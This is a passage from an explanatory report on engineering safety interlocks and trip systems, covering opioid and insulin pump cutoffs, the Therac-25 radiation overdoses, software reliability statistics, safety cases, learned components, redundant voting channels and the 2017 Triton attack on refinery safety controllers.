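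The 19 patients were women who had had gynaecological surgery. Fourteen had at least one safety pause and ten had an emergency stop, but none had a clinically significant respiratory event. All were satisfied with the pump, and their median pain score after 24 hours was 0 out of 10 at rest and 3 when moving. These results suggest that patients can get adequate pain relief even when the pump pauses often. The study doesn't show that the pump prevents deaths, because it had no comparison group and excluded people with sleep apnoea or serious lung disease. Sng and colleagues also acknowledge that faulty readings could cause false alerts.

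A follow-up trial is also small, with 40 participants listed in BiotechHunter's copy of its registry entry, *Vital Signs-Integrated Patient-Assisted Intravenous Opioid Analgesia for Post Surgical Pain*. For comparison, Weingarten and colleagues estimate that a trial would need about 50,000 patients to detect a halving of the use of naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose.

The largest published experience comes from a hospital group in Georgia, in the United States, where the pumps pause automatically if a patient's breathing crosses a set limit. The monitors measure carbon dioxide in the breath, which can reveal weak breathing up to two hours before oxygen saturation falls, especially in patients receiving extra oxygen, according to Maddox and Williams (2012) in *Clinical Experience with Capnography Monitoring for PCA Patients*. The first settings caused so many nuisance alarms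 that staff lowered the breathing-rate limit from 10 breaths a minute to 6 and raised the carbon dioxide limit from 50 to 60 mmHg. One reason for caution about such changes is that many of the alarms that had seemed a nuisance at the hospital turned out to be real events, according to a newsletter report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2006).

Maddox and Williams report no deaths, brain damage, intubations or transfers to intensive care from respiratory events in more than 5,000 patients, compared with three serious events in the two years before the hospitals introduced the monitors. These results cannot isolate the effect of the automatic pause, because the hospitals also trained staff, standardised prescriptions and had respiratory therapists check every patient at least every 12 hours. Maddox had received speaking fees from two companies that made the equipment.

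*Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* found that 10% of patients caused more than half of the alarms, which suggests that setting separate limits for a few patients could achieve most of the reduction in alarms. However, the patients with the most alarms are not always the safest ones to ignore. Weingarten and colleagues estimate that someone with mild sleep apnoea could set off a breathing monitor 80 times in a night, but sleep apnoea is a recognised risk factor for severe breathing problems on opioids.

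Sensors also add new ways to fail. If the pump stops only when it receives a command over a hospital network, a broken connection could leave it running. Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2012) studied the safety of such systems in *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*. Their method, described in the University of Pennsylvania's *Design and Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, combines simulations of the patient's body with model checking, an exhaustive search of a simplified model for unsafe states. They also proposed a design that remains safe if the network fails. The safety proof depends on the accuracy of the patient model, and real patients respond differently to morphine.

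### Automated insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so an insulin pump can safely stop only for a while. Too much insulin can lower their blood sugar enough to cause a seizure or unconsciousness, but without any, they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. A false stop therefore does more harm the longer it lasts, so evidence too weak to justify a long pause may still justify a short one.

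Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues tested a time-limited stop in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (2013). They randomly assigned 247 patients to pumps with or without a feature that suspended insulin for up to two hours when a glucose sensor showed a low level. Over three months, patients with the feature had 32% fewer episodes of low blood sugar at night. Their average blood sugar did not rise significantly, and nobody developed ketoacidosis.

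Newer automated systems adjust the insulin dose continually, so they also need a dose to give when the sensor signal disappears. They usually give a moderate background dose rather than none. After 20 minutes without readings, for example, the Omnipod 5 pump gives the lower of the patient's preset background rate and the rate it has learned. Patients then have to check their own blood sugar and decide on any extra insulin.

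The evidence for automated systems as a whole is good. In a six-month trial of 168 patients by Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), patients with an automated system spent 71% of their time in the target glucose range, up from 61%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. One patient in the automated group developed ketoacidosis after a pump failure. The trial did not test the fallback dose separately. A background rate that suits a patient on an ordinary night can be too high after exercise or too low during an illness.

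## Software interlocks, the Therac-25 and the limits of testing

Pumps and defibrillators apply their trip rules in software, so even a well-chosen limit won't protect patients if the program enforcing it is faulty. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

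### A radiation machine with its interlocks in code

A medical linear accelerator treats cancer with a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the narrow beam to a safe strength before the electrons enter the patient. For deeper tumours, the electrons strike a target that gives off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbs so much of the radiation that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment.

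The Therac-25 had a turntable that moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. In its "field-light" position, a mirror and an ordinary light showed staff where the beam would fall, and the beam itself had to stay off. The main hazard was running the beam at X-ray current with the turntable in any position other than the X-ray one.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had already built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 with a French company. Both were versions of older machines that could run without a computer, and they kept those machines' hardware safeguards. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam, as well as mechanical interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards, so software took over many of their functions. One programmer wrote the software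 over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program.

AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to the failures that could cause it. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced the number of programming errors and excluded any that remained, counting only computer failures caused by faulty parts or random disturbances. Yet the tree included a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10^-11, and another for the wrong mode, with 4 × 10^-9. Anyone who read only the labels would have thought the figures covered software errors too. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

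### Six overdoses

The rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation. A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it.

| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Loss of a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; death from cancer in November |
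| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Much lower than in the 1987 accident there | Skin ulcer and grafts; minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; death from complications after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Death after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Death from complications in April |

The doses are rough estimates. When clinics later simulated the faults, they measured very different amounts on different machines.

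False stops contributed to the harm. The Therac-25 halted so often for harmless reasons that one therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a "treatment pause", the operator could resume with a single key, up to five times in a row. At Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key after that stop and each of the next three. In the first Tyler accident, the display showed only 6 of the 202 prescribed units of radiation because the beam had overloaded the instruments that measured it. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear the patient. The operator resumed the treatment, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help.

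AECL's numbers also delayed the discovery of the faults. After the Hamilton accident, its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but they suspected a turntable switch and redesigned that part. The company then claimed the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", while admitting it was not sure of the cause. Staff at Yakima knew of this claim when they saw a striped burn on a patient's hip, and they did not believe the machine could be responsible. They x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

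### How quick typing caused the Tyler overdoses

The software ran several tasks side by side, and these tasks exchanged information through shared variables. It had a race condition, which is a fault that makes the result depend on the order in which tasks happen to read and change shared data. Leveson and Turner explain the fault from AECL's own description:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake. The task that set up the beam loaded the values for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
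2. The operator moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task then marked the prescription as complete.
3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the command line, all within the 8 seconds.
4. The edit should have made the beam task start again. That task called a delay routine several times while it set the magnets, and the routine looked for edits only while a "magnet flag" was on. The routine turned the flag off at the end of its first run, so the program missed any edit during the later delays.
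5. A separate task read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The beam task found the prescription marked as complete and passed control to the next stage. Nothing in the program compared the beam settings with the turntable.

The screen showed "beam ready", but the beam was set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons. The fault occurred only if the operator corrected the mistake within 8 seconds, so the danger grew as staff became faster at their work. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident.

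The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out the cause with the operator. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce the malfunction, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered. As a stopgap, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard.

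### The counter behind the 1987 Yakima overdose

The 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, it ran a test routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable called Class3. The program checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero.

Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold the numbers from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The Yakima operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to line up the patient, and he happened to give the "set" command during one of these passes. The program skipped the check and turned on the full beam with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in place.

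AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed value on each pass instead of adding one to it. The fault would have been hard to find by testing. Even if each press of the button had a 1-in-256 chance of landing on the bad pass, a tester who pressed it a hundred times would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, looked for the same error in his centre's Therac-20, which he used for teaching. Its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class started, then not again for months. Borger found that students' unusual sequences of edits triggered the Tyler bug, which blew the fuses. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault had never hurt anyone.

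The Therac-20 and Therac-25 come close to a natural experiment on independent interlocks, at least for the Tyler fault. They also show why a good record is not enough to justify reusing software. The routines had worked without injury in the Therac-20 because the hardware around them prevented injuries. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software in it.

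Others had asked for such hardware before the deaths at Tyler. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended in September 1985 that something other than the computer should verify the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator made the same request in November, but AECL did not install the hardware. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine until the company fixed it.

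The final plan of July 1987 added an independent circuit that shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse. The old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a fatal dose. AECL also fitted a separate position sensor to the turntable and an interlock to ensure the target and filter were in place for X-rays. After a fault in dose measurement, the operator now had to re-enter the whole prescription.

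These changes do not prove that hardware is always safer than software. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that moving a complicated function into hardware leaves the designer with the same complicated design to check. The single-pulse circuit was valuable because it was simple and separate from the program, and did not have to determine why the radiation was too strong.

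### What a clean test record can prove

AECL's quality assurance manager told the machine's users that its software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant "2,700 hours of use". Suppose that all of those hours had been free of failures and typical of hospital work. Let λ be the true number of failures per hour. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To claim a limit with confidence 1 − α, the tester finds the rate at which a clean record would have had a probability of only α:

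e^(−λt) = α, so λ = ln(1/α)/t

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3. After 2,700 hours without a failure, the tester can therefore claim a failure rate below 3/2,700, or about 1 in 900 hours. Even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of continuous use. Showing that a system meets that limit would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on one machine.

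The same formula gives the 4.6 billion hours mentioned earlier, about 526,000 years, for a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour at 99% confidence, since ln(100) is about 4.6. A single failure lengthens the test because it raises the limit at 95% confidence from 3/t to about 4.7/t, provided that nobody changes the program. A repaired program is a new program, so the old hours count in full only if the repair introduced no new fault.

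Functions that rarely have to act are much easier to test, because the tester can simulate one demand after another. The number of demands without a failure replaces t. Demonstrating a probability of failure on demand of 10^-3 at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 such demands, so the target for the Sizewell B software was feasible. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, yet acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The advice is realistic for a rarely used function. At 95% confidence, such a function can reach the threshold of SIL 4 after 30,000 demands without a failure, whereas one in continuous use would need 300 million hours.

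Tests must also resemble real use. Hours of use by slow typists provided almost no evidence about the Tyler fault in the Therac-25, and the Therac-20 in Chicago blew its fuses more often with some operators than with others. Testers can correct for this only if they know how people will use the machine, including how their habits will change.

### Debugging, track records and prior beliefs

Two papers from 1993 examined whether developers could confirm very low failure rates faster than by running the software and waiting for it to fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to the first failure is 10^10 hours. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the expected wait is 114 years.

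Butler and Finelli then considered reliability growth models, which use the failures found during debugging to predict how reliable a program will be after further repairs. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If the program handles ten inputs a second, the reliability target requires a probability below about 3 × 10^-15 per input. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the developers would have to find 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Accelerated testing helps only if the real system receives inputs infrequently. They estimated that testing a system with one input a month could take 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second, but a flight control system needs at least ten inputs a second.

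Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

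They also argue that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. By this reasoning, 2,700 hours without failure would justify an even bet on 2,700 more. An observer who believes after a thousand hours of tests that a program will typically run for a million hours before failing must have believed it almost as strongly before the tests.

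That prior belief could come from the developers' record, but records are short. If a company's method has produced ten programs and all of them met their target, the probability that the next one will also meet it, with no other information, is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. An 8% chance of missing the target is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new program is similar to the old ones and that the company knows all ten succeeded.

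Faster computers have changed part of this argument because developers can now run very long tests on emulators, programs that imitate the real computer, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. A thousand emulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete 4.6 billion hours in a little over five years. But another program has to check each output, and a mistake in that program could hide failures however long the test lasts. Littlewood and Strigini also object to being credited with a universal limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5. How much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, so Thomas's limit of 10^-4 an hour is better treated as a rough guide.

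Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, they may miss opportunities to reduce the risk if they only follow a standard. This is compatible with the 1993 papers, whose objection applies to the most extreme targets.

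### Coverage, review and proof

Because nobody can test for long enough, aviation's DO-178C also relies on the coverage rules described earlier and on independent review. At its stricter levels, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

Test coverage can miss faults like the Therac-25's. The program checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. A tester could satisfy even the strictest coverage rule for that decision with one test at zero and one at another value, and both would behave as designed. The rule does not require anyone to run the program until the counter overflows. Coverage also does not reveal missing code, such as the comparison between the beam and the turntable that the program lacked. Leveson and Turner report that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, including omissions, and that coding errors like those in the Therac-25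 are unusual.

An independent reviewer would have been more likely to ask why the program incremented a variable that only had to mean yes or no. Reviews also have limits. When AECL later hired a consultant to inspect the code, the consultant found no faulty paths in the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy, but could not be highly confident in them because the code was complex and time was short. AECL fitted hardware interlocks for both functions.

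Littlewood and Strigini criticise DO-178B, the previous edition of the aviation guidance, more fundamentally. In their summary, which they admit some people called a caricature, it required a very low failure probability, stated that nobody could demonstrate it, and accepted weaker evidence. Even if regulators had no alternative, as defenders argue, they still have to judge which practices make accidents rare enough, and Littlewood and Strigini are right that this is a question about probability. They also found no agreement among users of IEC 61508 on how reliable a program is if its developers followed the practices for a given SIL.

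One proposal is to treat checks that aim to remove every fault as evidence that a program may have none. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a shutdown program has no faults, and that it would fail on one demand in 10,000 if it had any. The probability that it fails on a given demand is then 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, but the 99% is difficult to justify.

Formal proof offers the strongest evidence of this kind because it uses logic or an exhaustive search to show that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input. Three switches reported the position of the Therac-25's turntable, so there were eight possible signals and, with two treatment modes, sixteen cases. The beam should come on in only two of them. If a small program decided only whether to allow the beam, an engineer could check it in all sixteen cases.

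But a proof applies only to a description of the machine. AECL found that one broken wire could make the turntable's signal ambiguous, and that a locking pin could extend when the turntable was far out of position. With such faults, the beam could come on at the wrong time even though the sixteen-case proof was still valid. Similarly, an engineer who treated Class3 as an ordinary whole number would prove that it never returned to zero. To find the fault, the engineer has to include the size of the byte in the description.

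In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that better tools could greatly reduce mistakes in proofs but would not remove mismatches between the description and the real world. They expected that proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such case at the time. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Designers therefore have good reason to keep an interlock's logic small enough to prove, and to keep the independent hardware even after it has been proved.

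### Safety cases

Engineers can combine test results, reviews and proofs in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting with an explicit claim, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

For the Therac-25, the main claim might have been that the beam never runs at X-ray current unless the target and filter are in place. Supporting claims would cover the position sensor, the logic that reads it, the device that cuts off the beam and the independence of these parts from the treatment program. Each would need its own evidence, such as records of sensor failures or measurements of how quickly the beam stops. In this form, the fault tree's assumption about software would have appeared as an unsupported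 claim that no remaining programming error could select the wrong energy.

A safety case can also make a false conclusion look convincing. When Yakima's staff asked whether the Therac-25 could have caused the first patient's burn, AECL sent two pages of technical reasons why it could not. The letter supported its argument with evidence, as a safety case does, but its conclusion was wrong. An independent reviewer with access to the accident reports could have challenged it, but AECL told the hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

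Doubt about the argument itself can outweigh the number it arrives at. Suppose that a safety case claims a failure rate of 10^-9 an hour, and that an assessor is 99% sure the argument is sound. If it is unsound, she thinks the rate could be 10^-5. Her expected rate is then

0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-5 ≈ 10^-7

This is a hundred times worse than the claim, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake, so lowering the calculated rate would hardly help. Separate kinds of evidence can reduce the doubt, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a successful development method followed by a long test without failures improves confidence only modestly.

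### Learned components

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on examples. A camera system that stops a saw when it recognises a hand, for instance, might contain a neural network, a program whose output depends on thousands or millions of numbers adjusted during training. Some of the methods above work better than others on learned components.

Statistical testing carries over best because it does not depend on how the component works. To show with 95% confidence that the camera misses no more than one hand in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent examples without a miss. Frames from one video of the same hand are not independent, so 3,000 of them would count for little more than a single example. The examples must also include the gloves, lighting and sawdust of the real workshop. Retraining the network produces a new component that needs new tests.

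Code coverage is almost meaningless for neural networks. A typical network's code repeats the same arithmetic, so one picture can run nearly every statement, while the network's behaviour depends on the numbers learned in training. A reviewer cannot trace each of those numbers to a requirement, but can check how the developers chose the training examples and whether they kept the test examples separate.

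Engineers can prove that a network's output stays within a range, or that small changes to a particular picture do not alter the result. To prove that the network recognises every hand, they would first have to define, in terms of pixels, which pictures contain one. If they could write that definition, they would have less need for a learned component. Proof is more useful for a network with a few well-defined inputs, such as speed and distance, because engineers can specify the dangerous combinations.

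Safety cases have no fixed list of methods, so they can accommodate these gaps. The University of York's SACE guidance (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) applies safety cases to autonomous systems. Developers define the system's operating conditions and must argue that it stays safe if it leaves them. For the saw, they would have to explain what happens when dust covers the lens. The guidance helps developers organise the argument, but they still need evidence that the camera detects hands reliably enough.

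International standards for AI and functional safety are still in development. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is to follow, and its first part will contain requirements. The comment period on the draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

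Conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment has the most established evidence of the arrangements in the technical report. It resembles the Therac-20's circuits, which guarded against faulty software. A simple circuit can limit the speed of a robot arm whatever its learned controller commands, and engineers can test that circuit with the older methods. More elaborate monitors can guard unverified software while it runs. But the saw's camera is itself part of the safety function, so if it fails to recognise a hand, a circuit that stops the motor only on the camera's command cannot make up for the failure.

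## Redundancy and independence, against chance failure and attack

A saw whose camera can fail to recognise a hand needs a second way to detect the danger, such as a circuit that senses skin touching the blade. Engineers call this redundancy, and they call each separate path for detecting a hazard and acting on it a channel. A second channel can stop the machine when the first has failed, unless the same event has disabled both. Such a common-cause failure may come from a blocked pipe, a mistake that two programmers both made, or a deliberate attack.

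### Voting between channels

In a one-out-of-two (1oo2) arrangement, the machine stops if either channel detects a hazard. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of two safety valves on one pipeline. If one valve sticks open, the other can still stop the flow. But the flow also stops if either valve closes by mistake, so two valves cause twice as many false stops as one.

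A two-out-of-two arrangement (2oo2) stops the machine only if both channels signal a stop. This makes false stops rare, but one dead channel is enough to prevent a necessary stop. The formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) give this arrangement twice the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a single channel.

Two-out-of-three voting (2oo3) avoids both weaknesses but needs a third channel. A single faulty sensor can neither block a stop nor cause one, because the other two can outvote it. Designers can also mix the arrangements. In another of Ye's examples, three pressure sensors vote two-out-of-three, and either of two valves can then stop the flow.

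IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety functions, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false stops. Ye observes that engineers often neglect this figure because they are preoccupied with the safety integrity level (SIL). Neglecting it can make the plant less safe, because every restart after a false stop gives operators another chance to make a mistake.

### What a second channel adds

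The shutdown function in the earlier worked example had a target PFD of 0.0002, but a single channel tested yearly reached only 0.0044. Suppose the designer adds an identical second channel in a 1oo2 arrangement. At t hours after a test, each channel has a probability of about λt of being broken. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both are broken is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval T between tests. With λ at 10^-6 an hour and T at 8,760 hours, the average is 0.000026, about 1/170 of the single-channel figure.

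Squaring the single-channel figure of 0.0044 would give 0.000019, which is too low because the chance of being broken peaks for both channels at the same time, just before a test.

The calculation still leaves out shared causes. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the usual way to include them, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures disables every channel at once. Against these failures the two channels are no better than one, so they add βλT/2 to the average:

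average PFD ≈ (λT)²/3 + βλT/2

If β is 5%, the result is 0.000026 + 0.000219 = 0.000245, which misses the target. Shared causes alone contribute more than 0.0002, so in this model adding a third identical channel would not meet the target either.

Testing both channels every six months lowers the total to about 0.00012, which meets the target. Staff could get almost the same benefit without extra tests by testing each channel once a year, six months apart. If they check the other channel as soon as they find a fault in one, a shared fault can stay hidden for six months at most, and the total is about 0.00013. Automatic self-checks help even more with the faults they can detect. If the equipment reports a fault at once and staff repair it within eight hours, the plant is unprotected for at most eight hours, whereas a hidden fault lasts six months on average with yearly tests.

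The table compares the arrangements, assuming yearly tests, a β of 5%, one false trip per channel every 100,000 hours, and repairs that take 24 hours.

| Arrangement | Fails to stop | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 demand in 230 | 1 in 11 years |
| 1oo2 | 1 demand in 4,100 | 1 in 6 years |
| 2oo2 | 1 demand in 110 | 1 in about 225 years |
| 2oo3 | 1 demand in 3,400 | 1 in about 220 years |

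Shared causes also account for nearly all the false stops in the last two rows. Without shared causes, 2oo3 voting would produce one false stop in almost 8,000 years.

The table understates how often 2oo3 voting fails, because a cause that disables only two of the three channels is enough to defeat it. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a Norwegian method that allows for these partial failures by doubling the shared-cause term for 2oo3. With that change, 2oo3 voting would fail on about one demand in 1,900.

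### Estimating the shared failures

The benefit of redundancy depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure. IEC 61508 provides a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as separation, training and the environment, and the answers give a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, looked for shared causes in about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested a β of 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas detectors and 20% for fire dampers, where the industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. All of their values for sensors and valves are above the IEC checklist's range. With a β of 12%, the shutdown function in the example would have a PFD of 0.00055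 if tested yearly and 0.00027 if tested every six months, so staff would have to test it about every four months.

These values are averages over very different sites. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, and others had far more than average. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) has since updated the handbook's β values with more recent experience. A designer who has only a generic β should at least repeat the calculation with a value two or three times as high.

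Lowering β requires finding what the channels share. Two pressure sensors may share a tap, the small pipe that connects them to the vessel, and solids can plug it. Separate taps solve that problem, but one technician may still miscalibrate both sensors. Using different types of sensors makes this less likely, although Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid mixed equipment because it is more complex and can lead to maintenance errors.

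### Independently written programs

Two copies of a program have the same bugs, so running them on two computers protects against a broken computer but not against a programming error. N-version programming is an attempt to solve this. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a program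 that had already undergone several million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

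Roughly half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. The common faults affected versions from both universities, so they did not come simply from habits learned in the same classroom. Some parts of the problem were probably harder for everybody.

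The result started a long dispute, mainly with Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. The critics blamed a "casual programming process" and too little testing. Knight and Leveson quote these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* and respond that their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, and that the programs in the critics' own published experiments had been much less reliable.

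The critics also cited a UCLA experiment in which only one of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical to a fault in another version. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and according to Knight and Leveson, the UCLA group never tested for that. The 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to write different programs.

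Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reported on a NASA project that used 20 programs from four universities. By Knight and Leveson's account, it reached the same conclusion as they did, and one of their critics had taken part in it. The critics may still be right that more disciplined development would leave fewer shared faults, but nobody had shown this. All of these experiments used students and fairly small programs, so they provide little evidence about professionals working on large systems.

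Voting still helped in the Knight and Leveson experiment, where groups of three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than a single version. Independent failures would have produced a rate of about 0.0001%. N-version programming can therefore be worthwhile, as long as nobody calculates its benefit by multiplying the versions' failure rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability levels that aircraft need.

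Two versions of a program are most useful where a disagreement between them can lead to a safe state. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two signalling programs turned the lights red. The system did not need to determine which program was right, and it failed dangerously only if both made the same mistake.

### The Triton attack

Voting and reliability calculations deal with accidental failures. In August 2017, attackers used malware now known as Triton against the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical refinery, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). These controllers were meant to shut down the process in dangerous conditions and were separate from the devices that ran the plant.

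Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* recounts the security company FireEye's findings about an attack on a plant. The attackers gained remote access to an engineering workstation, the computer staff use to program the safety controllers, and tried to reprogram the controllers from it. The application code in redundant units then failed a comparison check, and some controllers entered a failed safe state, which shut down the plant.

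The attackers "inadvertently caused a process shutdown" and later broke into a second facility, according to *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019). CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*, an entry in a legal database of cyber incidents, says their apparent aim was physical damage. If the controllers had accepted the new program, the plant could have kept running with no working protection.

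The workstation that could rewrite the safety controllers was not separated from the outside world. Redundancy inside the controllers could not make up for this, because every channel took its program from that workstation. An attacker with access to it could make all the channels fail together, so β for such an attack is close to 100%. The comparison between units did catch this attack, but it would not necessarily catch one that loaded the same working but harmful program into all of them.

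A PFD also does not describe the risk of an attack. In the worked example, the accident rate is the rate at which the pressure becomes dangerous multiplied by the PFD. This calculation is valid only if a failure of the function does not make a rise in pressure more likely. An attacker can disable the function and then raise the pressure while it is disabled.

### Protecting the stop path

If a machine can be stopped remotely, an attacker can block the stop command when it is needed or send a false one, which can kill if the machine is a moving vehicle. Remote control also means that the attacker can be anyone who can reach the network, not just someone near the button. Several kinds of protection reduce these risks, but each leaves gaps that others have to cover.

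**One-way links.** A plant often has to send readings from its safety system to an office. A data diode allows this with a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the office's end. No command can travel back, whatever software an attacker controls, because the office's end has no hardware to send it. The diode therefore also blocks a remote stop. If the plant needs one, it should have a separate channel that can carry only a stop command, so that an attacker who takes over the channel can halt the process but cannot reprogram the controllers. Staff who bring in updates on a memory stick also bypass the diode.

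A key switch on a controller can block changes to its program unless somebody on site turns the key. A remote attacker then needs help from someone inside the plant. Staff remove this protection if they leave the key turned for convenience, just as tape over a sensor defeats a guard. An alarm should therefore sound for as long as the switch allows changes.

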